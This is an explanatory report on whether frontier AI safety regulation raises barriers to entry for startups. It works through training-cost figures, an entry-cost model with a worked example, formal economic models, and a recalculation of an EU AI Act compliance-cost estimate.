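# Do AI safety regulations raise barriers to entry for startups, and can published government safety protocols lower them?

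## The question and the firms it concerns

AI safety regulations are laws that require developers of advanced AI models to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard against misuse and theft, and report what they found to a government or the public. The European Union, China and several American states have them. A common objection is that they create a barrier to entry, a cost or obstacle that new firms must overcome to compete and that burdens existing firms less. A startup has to hire someone to handle a new rule, which a large company can give to its existing legal department. But governments also publish technical standards, guidance, templates and test software that any developer may use, so a small firm can copy a government's test procedure instead of inventing one.

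Both claims are plausible, and they are compatible. Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different firms. "Startup" can mean a company with eight billion dollars or one with four employees and a subscription to another company's model. Whether a rule affects a startup depends mostly on what it trains and how much the training costs.

### What a frontier model is, and what one costs

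A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the leading edge of capability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use the term for the largest and most capable current systems, and name Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Laws need a more precise definition, so legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and American measures have mostly used 10^26.

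Compute is a stand-in for a model's dangerous abilities. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments would do better to regulate those abilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until training is over. A developer can, however, estimate compute before training begins.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Belfield puts that run at 2×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 25 times as much compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Grok 4 run used 246 million hours of time on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, from rental rates of about $2 per chip-hour and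 from hardware depreciation plus electricity. The two results agree, but both depend on the same count of chip-hours, which rests on xAI's rather vague public statements.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because each generation of chips provides more compute per dollar. An earlier paper by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), estimated that costs were growing two to three times a year, enough to push the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Documented costs have risen more slowly than either estimate. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or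 roughly doubling each year, and the top figure is still in the hundreds of millions. The true maximum is probably higher, because the chart draws on Epoch's database, which has cost estimates for only some models, and the newest runs are the hardest for outsiders to price.

At Grok 4's rate of about a dollar per 10^18 FLOP, training runs at the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million and $100 million. These figures would be about two and a half times higher using the midpoints of the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for two Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

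As that title suggests, though, the final training run accounts for only a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of it on the runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, spent $141 million and $216 million over comparable twelve-month periods, with about 23% and 12% going to final runs. Low cost figures for models often leave out some of the spending. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the widely quoted $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train it.

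A new firm might need less of this exploratory spending because it can see what worked for the leaders. If so, new firms should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

### Three kinds of startup

**Frontier startups** try to train models that rival the leaders'. Investors call many of them neolabs. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, uses the word for startups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, usually under founders from the big laboratories. They are rich by normal standards. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts the money raised so far at about $8 billion for Safe Superintelligence, $4.6 billion for Reflection AI and more than $2 billion for Thinking Machines. Any frontier safety law applies to such a firm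 once its training run exceeds the law's threshold, though some laws also require its revenue to exceed one. Staff may be scarcer than money at these firms. Safe Superintelligence has around 50 people, so a duty that takes ten staff would hurt it far more than one that costs ten million dollars.

**Smaller developers** train their own models below the legal thresholds. MiniMax, though now a listed company, gives a sense of their budgets. Its final training runs for a whole year cost about $32 million across several models. That is near the European threshold and well below the American one. Frontier laws mostly do not apply to such firms, as legislators intend. Casper and colleagues describe avoiding needless burdens on smaller developers as one advantage of thresholds. These firms usually still face lighter requirements, such as the documentation the EU requires for general-purpose models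 below its upper threshold.

The exemption may not last, because the thresholds are fixed while companies' training compute grows. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend continues, Epoch expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Belfield assumes that governments will raise the thresholds over time, and Casper and colleagues want a review every three to six months. If neither happens, rules written for the largest firms will also cover medium-sized ones, although no one voted for that. Young companies can already afford to cross the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Fortune (2026) reported in January, from Crunchbase data, that over 40% of seed and Series A money so far that year had gone into rounds of $100 million or more. One such round would pay for several training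 runs at 10^25 FLOP.

**Application firms** build products on another company's model. They are surely the most numerous group, and their cost of entry has little to do with training. They pay for access, and good models are cheap. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. Frontier duties fall on the developer of the underlying model, so they generally don't apply to these firms. They could apply to a firm that retrains an open model so heavily that the law treats the firm as a developer, and California's failed 2024 bill had a second threshold for that case.

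Two other kinds of rule do affect application firms. The first regulates how AI is used. A company that sells diagnostic software, for example, must comply with medical device rules regardless of who trained the underlying model. The second prevents a model developer from supplying its customers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and business customers lost access without warning or contractual remedy. This was an unusual export control, but a safety rule that delayed or blocked a release would also affect these customers through their supplier.

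### What the rules require, and what governments publish

Belfield sorted the early requirements into four groups: notice to the government before a frontier training run, information about security, reports on large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. Laws and proposals since then have focused on five duties, though few impose all of them.

- A written safety framework. The developer sets down which dangers it looks for, what test result would trigger extra safeguards or stop a release, and who in the company decides.
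- Model tests. Staff or contractors check whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it might escape its operators' control.
- An outside audit. An independent body repeats the tests or checks that the developer followed its own framework. Belfield notes that outside testers need structured access to the model and perhaps to the weights themselves.
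- Incident reports. The developer tells an authority about serious failures, usually within a fixed number of days.
- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection, and in 2024, according to Belfield, no company met the third, which is supposed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

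These differ a lot in price. A framework is a document, whereas security against a foreign intelligence service requires a company to rebuild how it works. A 50-person firm seems unlikely to manage that alone.

Belfield argues that the burden would be slight in any case, since organisations that can pay for frontier training can also pay for scrutiny, and compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development". This argument rests on proportion rather than measured compliance costs. It is fairly convincing for a firm about to spend $490 million on one training run, but it does not extend to application firms covered by a use-based rule.

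A published protocol is anything a government issues or endorses for developers to follow or use in meeting such duties. The strongest form is a standard that is binding or otherwise has legal force, so that a firm following it is presumed to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). Guidance has less legal force; it explains how a regulator interprets the rule, and a firm may depart from it at some risk. Templates give firms a document to fill in rather than draft, and free test software lets them run an existing evaluation on their own models instead of building one.

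A small firm might want published protocols even for counting compute, because it has to decide whether to include failed runs, synthetic data, and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs it used. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how to estimate compute and how much error is acceptable, with templates for the paperwork. In 2025 they found only two open sets of guidelines, a European Commission draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that represents large developers. Who writes the protocol also matters, since the Forum's version let a developer leave out the teacher model.

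### The barriers that exist without any rule

A startup that fails to reach the frontier would very likely have failed even without regulation, mainly because of the cost of compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. All the money Safe Superintelligence has ever raised would not cover that one quarter. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development rather than to serving a large customer base, which a newcomer would not have.

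A company that can afford AI chips may still be unable to get them. Epoch AI estimates that five large cloud and technology companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of these companies also sell AI models. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A newcomer has much less bargaining power than Anthropic. FutureSearch found that Reflection AI rents its compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

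Talent is another major cost. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the frontier models they examined. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that the heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts. That figure is second-hand and surely extreme, but it is consistent with the trouble neolabs have had keeping staff.

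Data is a weaker barrier. Human-written training material is expensive and synthetic material takes compute to generate, but a trailing firm can also train on the answers of a leading firm's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

Distribution means access to customers, and the evidence on it is thin. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Some of that gap reflects weaker models and a different home market, so the incumbents' better access to customers can't explain all of it.

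Belfield wrote in 2024 that no startup could raise the money for the training runs expected by 2030. That looks too pessimistic for today's runs, since several neolabs could pay for a training run like Grok 4's many times over, but it looks about right for everything a startup needs to keep up with the leading labs. FutureSearch's median forecast for the first neolab to have a top-five model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. FutureSearch explains its forecast in terms of chips, capital, hiring and research strategy, and does not mention regulation.

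Suppose a safety rule cost every firm it covered $5 million a year. That would be 1% of the cost of training Grok 4 once, and about 3.5% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. An application firm whose only funding is a $3 million seed round could not pay it.

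## How a safety rule can deter entry, and how a published protocol could offset it

The $5 million in that example was a monetary cost. A safety rule can also delay a firm or leave it unsure whether it will ever sell its model. A single condition for entry includes all three effects.

### The entry condition

Without any rule, a firm trains a model if it expects the model to earn more than the training costs. Write R for the revenue it expects, after running costs, and C for the cost of training:

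R > C

A safety rule adds paperwork and tests, which cost a fixed amount F. If the firm has to wait T months before release, it also keeps paying salaries and chip leases, at b dollars a month:

R > C + F + bT

The wait pushes revenue into the future, where it is worth less, so R shrinks by a discount factor d. And if an authority can refuse permission, the firm earns the revenue only with probability p. The full condition is

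p × d × R > C + F + bT

The p appears only on the left, because by the time a regulator refuses, the firm has already spent the money on the right.

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, training costs $60 million, which is between what runs at the European and American thresholds roughly cost. Paperwork and tests cost $0.8 million. The rule delays release by six months, during which the firm spends $5 million a month.

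Without the rule, the firm needs to expect more than $60 million in revenue to enter. Paperwork and tests raise that to $60.8 million, an increase that would deter almost no firm. The wait adds another $30 million, for a total of $90.8 million. At this rate, five days of delay cost as much as all the paperwork. If the firm also discounts future revenue at 20% a year and has a 90% chance of approval, it needs to expect about $110.5 million.

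The $30 million figure may be too high. Engineers can start on the next model while the current one waits, and a careful firm would have spent some of those months on testing anyway. But a 20% discount rate is probably too low for this industry, because a model that comes out six months late has to compete with better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A rule that makes every developer wait reduces that loss, but developers could still lose market share to models already on sale and to developers in other countries.

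An incumbent faces the same delay and may lose more money per month because it has more customers, but it can keep selling its old model in the meantime. A startup with one product has no revenue until release, so its investors have to put up $90.8 million instead of $60 million before they learn whether anyone wants the model. Some firms that satisfy the condition would still run out of cash before release.

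The length of the delay and the chance of refusal depend on the kind of rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses approval regulation, under which a developer needs a government licence before it trains a model, releases the weights or gives customers access. American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants work this way. If the licence is required before training, a rejected firm at least avoids spending the $60 million. A law that only requires a developer to publish a framework, run tests and report incidents has no approval step, so p is close to 1 and the delay may be short. With no delay, the figure in the example returns to $60.8 million. A rule that requires approval is therefore much more likely to deter entry than one that requires only testing and disclosure.

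### What a protocol changes

A published protocol can reduce several of these costs. The firm spends less on lawyers to find out what the law requires, and less on designing tests that each developer would otherwise have to design for itself. It is less likely to fail for a reason it didn't foresee, and the wait is shorter if the regulator has fewer questions. But a protocol doesn't reduce the cost of training, and the firm must still run the tests, pay for the compute they use and fix any problems they reveal.

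Suppose, again only for illustration, that a protocol cuts the cost of paperwork and tests to $0.5 million, halves the delay to three months, and raises the chance of approval to 97%.

| $ million, unless stated | No rule | Rule alone | Rule with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Paperwork and tests | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spending during the wait | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Total cost | 60 | 90.8 | 75.5 |
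| Discount factor for delay | 1 | 0.913 | 0.955 |
| Chance of approval | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Revenue the firm must expect | 60 | 110.5 | 81.5 |

The protocol removes a bit more than half of the extra burden, almost entirely by shortening the wait and improving the odds. If it cut paperwork to $0.3 million and changed nothing else, the firm would still need $109.9 million. So a template would help this firm little unless it also sped up the decision. The best measurements of whether published guidance does speed up decisions come from medical devices.

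Templates matter more to an application firm with a $3 million seed round, since $0.8 million of paperwork would use up more than a quarter of it.

### Why an incumbent might want the rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over entry is one of the main things they want from the state. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then sell less or leave the market, and the firm gains if the market price rises by more than its average cost.

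Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $5 million a year but keeps out a startup that would have taken $20 million a year of the incumbent's profit. The incumbent is $15 million a year better off, and it can truthfully say that it supports tougher regulation even though the regulation costs it money.

None of this requires corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes that point about regulated firms in general, which it says often shape rules in subtle ways that suit their business. It adds that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. The theory can't show that any particular safety rule is really meant to keep out competitors, because a developer that fears a catastrophe and one that fears competition might support the same bill. This difficulty came up in the fight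 over California's vetoed bill.

### Why an unknown firm might want it too

A rule can also raise R. A hospital that wants to buy an AI model can't easily check whether the model is safe. A large developer has a track record, and hospital staff don't risk their jobs by choosing it. A startup has no track record, but passing a test that the hospital trusts can substitute for one. The large developer can pass the same test, but it benefits less because it already has a track record.

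*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) makes a general version of this argument about Britain. Regulation can give firms more certainty, give buyers better information and increase trust in a technology, and a large accident could do to AI what the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. The paper's argument concerns AI as a whole. It could plausibly be extended to say that newcomers gain more than incumbents, but the gain would have to be large. In the example above, a firm that expected exactly $60 million without the rule would need 84% more revenue to break even under it, or 36% more with the protocol.

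The certificate also has to reflect how safe the product is. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys once auditability reaches a set minimum, so the vendor provides only that minimum, and how much harm it prevents depends on the penalties it expects. In a worked example with invented parameters, the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. If customers are locked in and nobody audits independently, the vendor reduces this only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero.

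All of these vendors meet the visible standard. A startup could use such a standard to win its first sale, but buyers who learn that certified products still cause harm will probably go back to trusting well-known firms. The model has only one vendor, so it can't show this shift. It does suggest that an independently checked protocol would help a newcomer more than a form that every firm fills in for itself.

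### When the protocol is the barrier

Writing a safety protocol takes expertise, and the people who know most about testing frontier models mostly work for the firms that already build them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accuses large technology companies of promoting standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different architectures will struggle to comply. That motive is hard to prove, but a standard based on one company's practices can create the same barrier even if the engineers who write it don't intend to exclude anyone.

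A protocol might require developers to monitor all use of their models for signs of misuse. An incumbent that runs its model on its own servers probably does this already, but a startup that releases its weights can't, however safe its model is. If the protocol also carries a presumption of conformity, the incumbent gets legal protection for what it was already doing, while the startup has to persuade the regulator that some other method is just as good.

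One response, proposed by Ritchie and colleagues, is to regulate by principle, with rules that set what developers must achieve but not how. That leaves room for new methods, but it brings back the cost of finding out what the regulator will accept, which a protocol was supposed to remove. They also propose to build on "what many companies are already doing", which would base the rules on incumbents' practices.

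A better compromise is a detailed protocol that is sufficient for compliance but not compulsory. A small firm can follow it exactly, and a firm with a different design can show that it gets the same result another way. This works only if the alternative route is practical. If the regulator takes three months to check a firm that followed the protocol and twelve months to check one that didn't, the second firm in the earlier example would spend an extra $45 million while it waited.

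### What the formal models assume and prove

Several recent papers model AI regulation mathematically. Most of them assume a fixed set of firms and analyze how much those firms will invest in safety, so they bear on entry only indirectly.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model to a particular field. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two firms agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then pays to bring the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist pays to raise it further. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, while revenue grows in proportion to the final safety level. Either firm can opt out, in which case both get nothing.

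In the paper's model, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can provably make the product less safe than no rule at all. The developer knows the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway, so it cuts its own investment and leaves the work to the specialist. In the paper's example, which sets all the cost and revenue parameters to 1, the firms reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but only 0.49 when the minimum is set at 0.49.

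The loss of safety is tiny, but the effect on profits is large. If the firms split revenue equally, the paper's formulas give each a profit of 0.1875 without the rule. Under the rule, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. The specialist might recover some of this through bargaining, since the firms negotiate after they know the rule. Still, this should worry an application startup more than the headline result, because a rule aimed only at the startup can eliminate most of its profit while raising its supplier's.

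Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the regulator sets both minimums slightly above what the firms would have chosen, safety and both firms' profits rise, because each firm can count on the other to do its part. In the same example, minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist double the final safety level and give each firm a profit of 0.25. But the model has no rival developer, and the closest thing it has to an entry decision is the option to walk away.

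The backfiring result depends on the model's setup. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing customer firms, and finds that minimum safety levels never reduce investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a strict rule can reduce profits so much that the customer firms refuse to use the AI or the provider leaves the market. The model therefore covers exit, but not entry by new providers. It also assigns the administrative cost of audits to the regulator, which leaves out the paperwork that startups complain about.

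Two other papers deal with rules about openness. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a regulator that exempts open-source models from some duties and has to decide how open a model must be to qualify. Its game has one developer and one specialist, but no entrant. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an entrant that releases a competing model in the second of two periods. In the main version the entrant always arrives, so no rule can keep it out, but an extension treats entry as a choice.

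Xu and colleagues find that a rule can help the entrant and still do harm. If the law requires the incumbent to publish everything, its customer can switch to the entrant more easily. The incumbent then stops trying to keep the customer and raises its price while it still can. The customer invests less in adapting the model, and in some cases this loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching.

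Entry can also fall short for reasons unrelated to compliance. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy a risky technology. Some rush to be first, while others wait for a rival to discover the dangers at its own expense, which leads to too little entry.

Only Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, make the barrier to entry their main subject, and they find that safety pressure can lower it. In their setup, an incumbent and a newcomer each train a simple statistical model, a linear regression. Each decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety, and users choose whichever model performs better. The incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely. The barrier to entry is the amount of data the newcomer needs to match the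 incumbent's performance.

The newcomer needs only a finite amount of data to compete, even if the incumbent has infinite data, because safety training lowers the incumbent's performance in a way that more data can't fix. When the incumbent's data is large but finite, the newcomer still needs less. Using a value estimated from real language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues find a middle range in which the newcomer's data requirement grows as the incumbent's data to the power 0.75. In that range, if the incumbent's data grows 16-fold, the newcomer's requirement grows 8-fold.

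This advantage comes entirely from the newcomer's looser standard. As the two standards converge, the newcomer needs far more data. Each time the incumbent's performance handicap halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, and about 15 times as much once the handicap is small. This supports lighter rules for small developers, but the newcomer enters by being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety". In their model, users care only about performance, so the trust argument doesn't apply.

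Jagadeesan and colleagues, Laufer and colleagues, and Tsoy all leave out fixed compliance costs and waits for approval, so their theorems can't show whether the entry condition above keeps many firms out.

### Whether more entry is desirable

Some economists think that more competitors would make frontier AI more dangerous, whereas the usual complaint about barriers to entry assumes that more competitors would be better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, an extra laboratory makes the others go faster, because each has one more rival to beat and treats a smaller share of the danger as its own. In the main calibration, the chance of a catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

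The 75% is an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect is more informative than the levels. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different approach and reach a similar conclusion, that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. They find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances, but so can entry by a cautious public developer.

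These are serious arguments against helping more companies compete at the frontier, but they have little bearing on most startups. The laboratories in Gan's model all have equal compute, and a firm with $60 million for training has far less than the leading laboratories. Keeping competitors out is also a weak remedy in Gan's model. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while holding all three to the same limit on research speed lowers it to 6%.

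Ritchie and colleagues argue that most of the gains from AI will come from its use, and that competition will pass much of the value on to users. For a government that wants those gains, lowering barriers to frontier development therefore matters less than helping firms and public services adopt AI.

A weakness here is the reliance on competition among developers, which barriers to entry threaten. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expects the gains from AI to be stronger if markets stay open at every stage, from chips to applications. It finds that prices for language models have fallen and that different developers have repeatedly taken the technical lead, but it expects the risks to competition to grow. An essay from the Civitas Institute, an American think tank, argues that the public loses just as much when regulation protects incumbents as when consolidation does.

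A few large frontier developers might be enough to keep prices down, but new firms must still be able to replace any that fall behind. Anthropic, now one of the largest, was a startup in 2021. For application firms, entry and adoption don't conflict. Most people will come to use AI through these firms, so a rule that keeps them out also slows adoption.

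## An estimate of what European rules would cost a frontier developer

The hypothetical developer in the entry example spent $0.8 million on paperwork and tests. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published a similar estimate in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, as negotiators prepared to settle the final text of the EU's AI Act. The estimate was based on the strictest proposal for general-purpose models then under discussion, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, have independent experts evaluate the model, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system, which is a set of documented internal procedures for keeping a product within the rules.

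The final law replaced Article 28b with different duties, so the estimate is out of date. It still seems to be the most detailed public estimate of what safety duties would cost a frontier developer, and it is simple enough to recalculate from its components.

### How the numbers add up

The Future Society assumes that internal tests of each model trained with 10^24 FLOP require five extra full-time staff for three months. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year. The other two are specialist testers on €424,906, the top salary in an Anthropic job advertisement. Their combined pay for the three months is about €362,500. The estimate also assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the work a third longer, so the team needs four months at 10^25 FLOP and just over five at 10^26.

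Independent experts work on outside tests for ten days a month at $3,000 a day, with help from one and a half of the developer's own staff. With €30,000 in flat fees, a one-month evaluation costs about €92,000. A model that fails needs a second evaluation. The Future Society puts the chance of failure at 10% for a 10^24 model, so the expected cost is 1.1 times €92,000, or about €101,000. At 10^26 it assumes a tougher three-month evaluation, at €216,000 each time, and a 90% chance of failure, so the expected cost is about €410,000.

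Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 at every size. About €330,000 of that is for the quality management system, a figure that comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission. Their €330,000 already includes €30,000 for documenting the product, so The Future Society has probably counted that €30,000 twice. Its estimate also leaves out the €71,400 a year that Renda and colleagues allow for keeping the system running.

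| € thousand, unless stated | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | 363 | 483 | 644 |
| Outside tests | 101 | 138 | 410 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total | 824 | 981 | 1,414 |
| Assumed investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| The same share if compliance cost ten times more | 13.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

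The Future Society gives 1.34% for the smallest model because it added up rounded percentages. Compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of investment for that model as for the largest one, because investment grows 33-fold between them while the cost of compliance less than doubles. Critics of safety rules describe this pattern, but the share is small even for the smallest model.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, so the last row multiplies every compliance cost by ten. The added cost would still be negligible for a developer with €2 billion to invest, but one with €61 million would pay an extra 14%, enough to put off a firm that expected only a modest profit.

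### A percentage of what?

The investment figures are a bigger problem than the compliance costs. The Future Society assumed that every developer, regardless of model size, has a payroll of about €41 million, which is half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that payroll makes up more than two-thirds of the investment. A company with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million, and compliance would cost 3.5% of that amount.

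The investment also includes the full purchase price of the chips. The Future Society justifies this by noting that leading developers had to buy their own because cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out. But a developer still owns the chips after the run and can train its next model on them. Belfield uses Epoch AI's figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, whereas The Future Society puts the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million. The gap is wider at 10^26 FLOP, where *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives about $100 million and The Future Society €1.99 billion.

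For a startup that rents its chips, the cost of compliance is best compared with the rent. At Grok 4's rate, a run at 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. Compliance would cost €981,000, or about $1.06 million at the exchange rate The Future Society used, which would add 11% to the cost of the run. For a run at 10^26 FLOP, compliance would add about 1.5%.

Those percentages overstate the burden, because a developer also spends a lot on experiments. If final runs take 12% to 23% of research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, a firm with a $10 million final run spends roughly $43 million to $83 million on research compute in total. Compliance would then equal 1% to 2% of that total. If compliance cost ten times as much, it would equal 13% to 24%, and some firms near the European threshold would probably give up or train a smaller model.

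### What the estimate leaves out

The Future Society's estimate includes the testers' salaries but not the cost of the delay while they work. On its assumptions, outside evaluation of a 10^26 model takes an average of 5.7 months, including a likely second attempt. At $5 million a month, the figure from the entry example, the delay would cost up to $28.5 million, compared with about $1.5 million for everything in the estimate.

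Article 28b also called for an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but the estimate includes nothing for protecting model weights. It also leaves out fines and lawsuits. The Future Society assumes that every model passes on its second attempt, so the estimate excludes the cost of withholding a model. It also excludes the cost of fixing whatever made the model fail the first time.

The estimate also omits the cost of building a testing team, which is less obvious but matters more for newcomers. The five extra staff are in addition to the testing teams that, according to The Future Society, all the affected companies already had. A new company would have to build such a team, and would also have to persuade two people who could earn €424,906 at Anthropic to join it instead.

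The Future Society favoured regulation. It concluded that the costs were negligible and recommended binding rules for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards that were stricter than those under negotiation. Several of its assumptions raise the estimate, such as using San Francisco salaries, which it says are two to three times European ones. But these matter less than two choices that make the burden look smaller: the estimate leaves out delay and uses very large investment figures.

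### How the law and the cost of training have changed

The Future Society found the highest share for a developer at 10^24 FLOP, but that developer falls below the threshold in the Act as adopted and avoids most of the testing. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

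The 10^25 FLOP threshold covers many more models than it did in 2023, when The Future Society counted two. By early 2025 Epoch AI had counted 30, a figure cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that the largest models will each cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train in late 2027, and compliance is becoming a trivial share of that. But a training run of any fixed size gets cheaper as chips improve, while the salaries of lawyers and testers don't fall. Compliance will therefore take a growing share of the budget of a newcomer that trains just above the threshold, unless the Commission raises the threshold or the tests get cheaper.

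Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for frontier developers under the final rules. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives no figure. Its only remark on cost is that assessing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

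*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers some indirect evidence. It compares the code's safety measures with what large developers already say they do. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. It doesn't test whether the companies comply with the code or follow their own documents. If they do follow them, the code adds little to incumbents' costs, while a newcomer has to pay for practices that its rivals already have.

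### American reporting hours

The US Department of Commerce proposed a much narrower rule in September 2024. It would have required companies that trained sufficiently large models or owned sufficiently large computing clusters to file quarterly reports describing their training plans for the next six months, how they protected their model weights, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

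The department estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours among 15 companies and gets 333 each, or about two months' work for one person. In The Future Society's estimate, internal tests alone would take one person 15 months. The difference makes sense because the American rule asked companies to report their test results but did not require them to run any tests.

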